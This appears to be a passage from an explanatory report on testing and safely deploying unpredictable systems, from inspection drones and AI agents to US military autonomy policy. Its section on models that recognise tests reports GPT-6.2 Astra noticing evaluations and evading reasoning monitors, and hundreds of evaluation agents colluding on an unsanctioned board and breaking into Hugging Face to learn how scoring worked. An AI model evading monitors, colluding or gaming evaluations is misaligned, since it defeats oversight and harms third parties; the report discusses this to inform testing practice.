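Forecasts of what the next models will be able to do are based instead on trends in measured ability. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

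A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase each year. If this trend continues, the best public models in late 2027 will complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 270 hours. A manager can use the trend to plan which kinds of work to consider handing over to models. Over the past two years, it would have been a better guide than assuming that models would not improve.

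The horizon is less helpful to someone deciding whether to give a model a particular task today. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the 27-hour tasks, and the figure does not show which half. Most operators also want better than even odds. We can roughly estimate how much shorter the tasks would have to be by assuming that every minute of work carries the same independent chance of an error that ruins the task.

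| Success rate required | Longest task for a model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

These figures show why a system that can do half of all three-day jobs might still need supervision on a half-hour job. METR did not measure them, and the real times could be much longer or shorter.

METR's headline figures also come from tasks with answers that a program can check. METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the bridge inspectors cannot use a horizon for software to work out one for inspection reports. A horizon also does not describe how an agent fails. An agent that stops and reports that it cannot finish and an agent that deletes the photographs have both failed, but the second does the inspectors far more harm.

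### How errors add up over many steps

An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. People often estimate its reliability by multiplying the success rates of the steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 90%. A small error rate can therefore matter a great deal over a long task. But an agent's steps are not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower.

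Errors may cluster in certain tasks. An agent might misunderstand one task in ten and get 10% of its steps wrong, but make no errors in the other nine tasks. It would then get 99% of all steps right and complete 90% of the tasks without an error. Agents can also repair mistakes. A programming agent that runs its own code will often see an error message and fix the fault. If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong but repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and about 90% of 100-step tasks succeed.

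Other kinds of dependence between steps make long tasks more likely to fail. Testers may measure the 99% success rate on single steps that start from a correct position. In service, each step starts from the results of earlier steps, which may contain errors. If the success rate then falls to 98%, the chance of 100 good steps falls to 13%. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, cite evaluations in which agents failed on long tasks because of accumulated small mistakes and changes of strategy, rather than one wrong answer.

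Dependence also reduces how much testers learn from each trial, as it did when the drone's testers sampled only 30 days of weather. If errors cluster by task, ten tasks of 100 steps provide closer to ten independent observations than 1,000. To estimate how often an agent finishes its work properly, testers need to run many whole tasks, which is slow and expensive when each task takes hours.

### Eight assumptions behind ordinary testing

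In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a programme in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues examine what such testing can show. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly from the US, Britain and NATO, and identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the practices depend on. They argue that agents weaken all eight. The examples in the table come from scenarios they imagined in *command and control*, the work of directing military forces.

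| Assumption | How an agent could break it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | It reassigns a maintenance unit in one case and the unit protecting the main attack in another, and testers count both as "reassigning a unit" |
| Testers can specify the inputs | It decides which ships' sensors to consult, so its inputs change along with the test conditions |
| The connected systems are known and fixed | An ally's system joins the network after certification |
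| Repeated trials are independent results from a stable process | Two headquarters give it the same problem and receive different plans |
| Test results stay valid until someone declares a change | It carries its own guesses from one watch to the next in its memory, while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It changes its priorities, and observers cannot tell whether it is responding to new intelligence or has misread the commander |
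| Parts behave in the whole system as they did alone | Three agents write sound plans for supply, strikes and intelligence, but each assumes different dates |
| An operator can supervise the system | It makes recommendations faster than an officer can check them, and approval becomes routine |

The first assumption is the basis of equivalence classes. Testers can usually judge each output of a conventional program by itself, but they have to judge an agent's whole trajectory, because an agent can reach a good final result through bad steps. If the inspectors' agent produces a correct report but overwrites last month's photographs, a test that checks only the report will record a success. Two requests that look alike may also lead to very different trajectories, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

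An AI agent's inputs are hard to specify because the agent finds many of them itself. Testers can set up the scenario and choose the available tools, but they have less control over what the agent will read. Retrieved text can also act as an instruction, so text that passes a format check may still be harmful.

Older systems had some of these problems too. Ten seconds was too little time for the Patriot crews to supervise an automatic mode, and any system that learns in service can stop behaving as it did in tests. An agent's behaviour can also change as its memory fills over a month of work, without a new version number to prompt engineers to repeat the tests.

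Richard and colleagues did no empirical testing, and say they mostly infer this strain from the properties of agents and the descriptions of testing methods. They add that classified programmes and the informal skill of experienced testers may already deal with some of the gaps. The list is therefore most useful as a set of questions to ask about a particular agent. For example, an agent with no lasting memory, three fixed tools and one user would satisfy several of the assumptions reasonably well.

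Outside research supports some of the inferences more than others. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents gradually departed from their assigned goals under pressure or in long tasks, which is relevant to the sixth assumption. The best evidence concerns the fourth assumption, because anyone can check repeatability by running a system again.

### How much results change from run to run

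*Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* tested twelve language models for automating assessment, with three independent runs each. Most were highly accurate when they completed the task. But several that were flawless on one run failed outright on another, and the researchers concluded that these failures, not differences in accuracy, determined which models were fit to use. The models were not acting as agents, so this variation appeared even without long chains of steps.

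Someone who ran such a model only once could easily have ranked it among the best. The researchers cite another study that compared rankings from single runs with rankings based on the majority result of three runs. In 83% of cases, the single run reversed the order of at least one pair of models.

Three runs are better than one but still very few. A model that fails completely on 10% of runs has a 73% chance of getting through three without a failure. Ruling out a 5% failure rate at 95% confidence takes 59 runs with no failures.

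The variation can also hide real differences between designs. Richard and colleagues cite work by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) on ten recent ways of coordinating several agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the differences between repeated runs of the same system. A buyer who chose one of those seven for its better score may have relied on a difference that was due to chance.

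### Models that recognise tests, and agents that act together

A trial is evidence of how a system will behave in service only if the system would behave the same way in both, and a model that recognises a test might not. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised is weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users, though this finding does not show that it behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it. Repeating the test would not help, because a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only in tests would produce the same clean record. A model's written reasoning may give some warning, though the system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better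 in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Testing agents one at a time can also miss what they do together, as it would have with the driverless taxis that blocked an intersection. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The evaluation's designers had treated each agent as a separate trial, but the agents shared information and acted on it.

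## How to put a system into service when some behaviour cannot be predicted

Suppose the bridge-inspection company has finished its trials. Its drone has made 2,995 clean flights, its crack detector has a known weakness in low winter sun, and nobody can list the other conditions in which either will fail. The company can still use the drone responsibly by restricting it to conditions the evidence supports, limiting the harm an unexpected failure can do, starting on a small scale, watching the results, and deciding in advance when the old test results will no longer apply.

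### Narrowing the operating envelope

The company can start by excluding conditions its trials did not cover, such as coastal bridges, although it loses some business by doing so. Operators also have to be able to check the limits. They can measure whether the wind is above 9 metres per second, but two operators would probably disagree about what counts as an "unusual shadow".

A limit that developers assume but never tell operators gives no protection. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, describes a failure in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot battery did not intercept a Scud missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's clock lost precision during long continuous operation. It counted in tenths of a second, but the binary number it used for a tenth was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for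 about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error had grown to

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}$$

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they had not prioritised it because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. If crews had known to restart it every eight hours, the error would have stayed below 0.03 seconds, or about 50 metres of the Scud's flight.

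### Damage potential

An operating envelope helps only with failures that somebody expects. For unexpected failures, Scharre uses *damage potential*, the damage a failing system could do before a person could correct it. It depends on how hazardous the task and surroundings are, and on the time between failure and correction. For weapons, Scharre adds the speed of attack, the amount of ammunition on board and the distance the weapon can cover. A bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs has a much higher damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

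A system's damage potential can depend on where people use it. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car, which is much less hazardous on a closed track than on city streets full of pedestrians. An unexpected swerve might dent the car on the track but kill someone in the city. A test record good enough for the track may therefore be far too weak for the city, even though the car and its failure rate are the same.

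Permissions have a similar effect on an AI agent. Suppose the inspectors' agent tidies their archive at 200 photographs a minute and one day starts deleting the wrong ones.

| What the agent may do | Photographs lost before someone corrects it |
|---|---|
| Delete freely, with a check every 30 minutes | Up to 6,000 |
| Delete at most 50 a day | 50 a day until someone notices |
| Propose each deletion and wait for approval | None, if the inspector spots the mistake |
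| Move photographs to a folder that keeps them for 30 days | None, if someone notices within 30 days |

These arrangements let the company work out the losses from a failure without knowing why the agent would fail, though none of them makes failure less likely. A failure rate measured in trials may be wrong by a factor of 100 in new conditions, but a cap of 50 deletions still holds if the storage system enforces it. An instruction to the agent to make no more than 50 deletions would be much weaker, because it relies on the agent, whose behaviour is in doubt.

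Scharre also relates potential damage to the kind of human control. A *semi-autonomous* system stops after each task and waits for approval. A *supervised* system continues unless a person stops it, and a *fully autonomous* one runs where nobody can intervene in time. Scharre concedes that a person may not notice a failure until after it has happened, but they can still prevent the next one. A semi-autonomous weapon might attack one wrong target, while a fully autonomous one could, at worst, keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Human control doesn't limit the damage if the person has too little time or information to intervene, as with the Patriot crews who had ten seconds to veto a shot.

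A fault does more damage when many identical copies of a system share it. If 40 offices use the same agent and install the same faulty update, they could lose 240,000 photographs in half an hour. Scharre therefore wants militaries to add up the potential damage from all the weapons of one type that are operating at the same time.

### Run-time limits

Engineers can also have a simple program watch a complex component while it works, and override it when it approaches a stated limit. They can test the simple program thoroughly or even prove it correct, so they can accept some unpredictability in the complex component. Many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a limit of this kind. When the aircraft's computer predicts an imminent collision with the ground, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. (The complex component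 here is the pilot, who may have passed out.)

The inspection drone's rule of stopping within a metre of a wall is a run-time limit too, and it has a weakness that its developer could easily overlook. A drone moving at speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a braking rate *a*, needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. If it takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 0.4 metres at a speed of 1 metre per second but 6 metres at a speed of 5. The rule prevents a collision only at speeds below about 1.8 metres per second. The developer can make the stopping distance depend on speed, but a strong tailwind would weaken the braking, so the new rule would also need to allow for wind.

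Somebody has to specify the unsafe condition in terms that the program can measure. This is fairly easy for the distance to a wall, but much harder for a missed crack, because if the company had a simple program that could recognise missed cracks, it would already be using it to find cracks. A rule could block the inspectors' agent from using the delete command, but the agent could do the same damage by replacing a photograph with a blank one.

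The automatic response can also be dangerous. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then misjudged the kind of collision and tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Pulling over is reasonable after many minor collisions, but not when someone is under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. For the inspection drone, stopping in mid-air may be safe over a river with a full battery but dangerous over a motorway with an almost empty one.

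### Starting small and watching the results

Even with these limits, the company would be unwise to send drones to every bridge on the first day. It can use its record so far to decide how large the next stage should be. After *t* flights without a failure, the zero-failure bound puts the failure rate below about 3/*t* at 95% confidence. If the rate were that high, the next *n* flights would bring 3*n*/*t* failures on average. If the company can accept an average of one failure per stage, each stage can be a third as long as the whole record so far. Going from 300 flights to 3 million would then take about 32 stages, assuming no failures.

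The company can expand much faster if a failure only breaks a propeller. If it can accept ten failures per stage, each stage can be more than three times as long as the record, and seven stages are enough. Making failures less harmful can therefore get a system into wide use sooner.

This calculation assumes conditions stay the same from one stage to the next. When the company adds night flights or rain, it should start with a small number again. Adding one condition at a time makes a failure easier to trace. The company should decide beforehand which events would make it stop, because after a collision its managers will be tempted to call it a one-off. Staging does not protect against a fault that depends on the date.

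The company also has to look for missed cracks. Suppose its drones photograph 10,000 cracks a year and the detector misses 3% of them. An inspector who rechecked a random 5% of all the photographs would find about 15 missed cracks, and about 30 if the miss rate doubled. That would normally be enough to notice the change within a year, although a bridge with a missed crack might fail sooner.

The company can get an earlier warning by comparing new photographs with those from the trials. If the new ones become much darker in November, it can investigate before anyone has found a missed crack. Engineers call such a change in the inputs *data drift*. But a program that measures only brightness will not detect salt on the lens unless the salt changes the brightness.

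### When test evidence expires

The company also needs to record which versions, conditions and uses its trials covered, and which changes would make it repeat them. A sensible plan for the drone and the agent might look like this:

| Change | Trials to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the crack detector | Detector trials on old and new photographs |
| New propellers | Flight trials, and detector trials if vibration blurs the photographs |
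| Work in a new region | Trials in weather and on concrete that the old region lacked |
| Agent's memory grows larger than in the trials | Whole tasks with a memory of the new size |
| A year with no known change | A random sample of the earlier trials |

The last row covers changes that nobody has noticed. Very strict rules would also do harm. If a company had to repeat every trial after every correction, it might leave known faults in service, like the one at Dhahran, where soldiers died while a correction was available.

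US medical regulators have a way to reduce this conflict. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before it makes a significant change to a medical device, which is a problem for software that developers want to retrain often. In December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each might bring. It can then make those changes without another application if it follows the plan.

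For example, a plan for software that finds tumours might allow retraining on new scans as long as accuracy on a fixed set of test scans does not fall. To use the software on children for the first time, the manufacturer would have to apply again. The manufacturer and the FDA agree on what evidence an update needs before there is pressure to release it. But the plan covers only changes the manufacturer intends to make, so it does not help much when a hospital buys a new scanner and the images change but the software does not. Manufacturers also have to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but a hospital may not realise that a tumour was missed because of the software.

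### The assurance case

Someone has to judge whether all these measures are enough. Developers of safety-critical systems often present their reasons in an *assurance case*, a structured document that connects a claim about the system to the evidence for it through an explicit argument. (A safety case, such as Waymo's, is an assurance case about safety.) The company might write this one:

| Part | Content |
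|---|---|
| Claim | On coastal bridges, the drone will hit the structure on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights |
| Evidence | 2,995 flights without a collision, all at inland bridges |
| Argument | Coastal bridges are no harder to inspect than inland ones, so the same failure rate applies |

Gusts and salt spray could make coastal bridges harder than inland ones, so the argument from the inland trials may not hold on the coast. A reviewer would not find this gap by checking the flight logs and the statistics, which contain no mistakes. The company can fly trials on the coast or restrict the claim to inland bridges. It would find such gaps more easily if it wrote down what would make each step of the argument false.

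In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the hazard. An assurance case makes assumptions easier to challenge, but only if the people who write and review it are willing to find that the system is unsafe.

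### Whether accidents can be prevented

Researchers disagree about how much any of this can achieve. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are *complex*, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that one failure quickly leads to the next. Ding explains that managers of such systems have two needs that an organisation cannot fully meet together. They need central authority because tight coupling makes small mishaps escalate fast, but they also need the people on the spot to make decisions, because in a complex system only those people understand the problem.

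Ding gives the example of a false alarm in 1979, when US forces began preparing to retaliate against a Soviet nuclear attack that was not happening. The causes included data from a training tape and a momentary circuit failure at a ground station, a coincidence that hardly anyone would have predicted.

Scharre agrees with Perrow that people can make such accidents rarer but cannot rule them out. Arithmetic supports this for a large fleet. If 100 drones each fly once a day for ten years, and an average of one flight in 100,000 fails, there is a 97% chance of at least one failure. But the expected total is fewer than four failures in 365,000 flights, which many people would consider an excellent record.

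Other researchers replied to Perrow by studying *high-reliability organisations*, which use hazardous technology and have very few accidents. US Navy aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines are the usual military examples. According to Ding, these researchers emphasise deference to expertise, learning from failures, and flexible authority. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing. This answers Perrow's dilemma because the organisation is centralised in routine work but lets the nearest competent person decide in an emergency.

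Accident records cannot easily settle the dispute, because Perrow's supporters can attribute a long safe period to luck and his critics can blame an accident on a poorly run organisation. Scott Sagan studied near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, where both sides might expect to find support. He found that a good safety record had concealed a worrying number of close calls, and concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the evidence favoured Perrow.

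Ding thinks both sides start too late, because they look mainly at how military organisations use a system once they have it. Developers make most decisions that affect safety long before then. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that put 70 to 90% of such decisions in the concept stage. Military software projects have usually followed a *waterfall* model, in which developers fix the requirements, then design, build and test the system in that order. Operators try the system near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

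In Ding's account, this leads to accidents by producing confusing interfaces, leaving weaknesses undiscovered and making known problems too costly to fix. Hawley told him that one early Patriot interface was so error-prone that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

Ding tests the argument on four cases. Three are accidents: the Vincennes shootdown, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The McCain's crew had been moving control of the ship between touch-screen stations and wrongly believed they had lost steering. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations also found problems with the ship's navigation software. Ding traces all three accidents to early design decisions and weak ties between developers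 and operators. The fourth case is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where the US military used software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops in short cycles with frequent feedback from users. Ding concludes that this approach reduced the risks.

The cases give good reason to think that development matters, but they cannot show how much. Ding chose three accidents in which software played a part, and did not compare the accident rates of systems built in different ways. Many waterfall projects may have produced safe systems. His view that a better military culture could not have prevented the Dhahran failure is also debatable, because an organisation keen to learn from its users might have found out how long they ran the computer. He accepts that even operators who take part in development will not foresee every use.

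The bridge company can act on both theories by having drone operators try early prototypes and rewarding them for reporting near-collisions. Capping the damage is still worthwhile because it helps even if both measures fail.

### What US rules require of military systems

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the department issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce both the probability and the consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks.

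The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every target. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. The department must test it realistically, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Garamone (2023) adds in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and safety rules.

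The rules may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, warning that a rapid revision could put US troops and allies at risk and asking how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if it shortened testing.

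The memorandum also calls for AI systems to be "robust", which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. That is a reasonable aim but very hard to demonstrate in trials. Controllability, which the memorandum defines as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, is easier to check.

A weapon's category can depend on orders as well as design. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) points out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous purely because of policy, although they could act fully autonomously. A change of orders could therefore immediately raise such a weapon's damage potential without changing its hardware or software.

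The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more detailed rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must withhold some of the test data from the developers and include examples unlike the training data. They must also assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions across its operating envelope, including when it leaves the expected range, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. These assessments test predictability directly, which accuracy scores alone would not do.

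Under the manual, each programme needs a plan for monitoring changes in the system or its environment after fielding, and criteria that trigger new tests. Test organisations must enable timely detection of data drift and support safeguards such as automatic alerts, shutdowns and a return to an earlier version. Each programme sets its own criteria, so a weak plan could still comply. Unlike the FDA, the Pentagon is also the buyer and often wants the system soon.

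The manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, until test methods for them mature. It therefore leaves out the language-model agents that are hardest to predict and least likely to satisfy the eight assumptions behind ordinary testing. The exclusion reflects the current state of the methods, but the Pentagon is not waiting for them to mature before it uses such agents.

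### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major US weapons. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to reduce its staff to at most 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. He argued that the unnecessary functions were slowing the delivery of weapons and wasting money, and he expected to save about $300 million a year.

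The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. Its report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. Even if all 46 people Hegseth's limit allows only assessed weapons, each would have nearly four programmes. Staff told GAO they had received more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

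The staff thought the cuts had raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the military services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. These warnings came from people whose office had just lost many of its members, and GAO did not report that any particular weapon had failed because of the cuts. But it would be difficult to know so soon, because test reports do not include shortfalls that the testers missed.

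Oversight of systems in service also looks uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey, published in October, of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operation. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages this. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. The division that teaches the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February.

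In January, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He applied this view to defences against drones in a memo signed on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, and will not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November.

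A base under attack from drones may well be safer with a partly tested defence than with none. Time-limited approvals are a sensible way to field such a system in stages, if someone reviews the new evidence before renewing them. How much testing to skip should depend on how much harm the system could do. A passive sensor that fails may miss a drone, while a gun that fires at the wrong aircraft could kill its crew. The memo's rules partly reflect this difference, since they exempt passive sensors from an extensive legal review. The rule about material changes is the weak point, because someone has to recognise that a change is material, and the officials who granted the first approval may not know how conditions differ at the next base.

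The Pentagon also wants to learn more from use. Under Project Agincourt, a programme to adopt autonomous systems faster, it will decide which systems to buy in quantity based on their results in competitions, exercises and combat. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders as promising that systems "will not be declared ready on paper". This should produce more realistic evidence than many trials do, and involve operators earlier, as Ding recommends. But exercises are expensive, so each system will go through only a few. If a system completes ten without a failure, the zero-failure bound rules out only failure rates above 26%.
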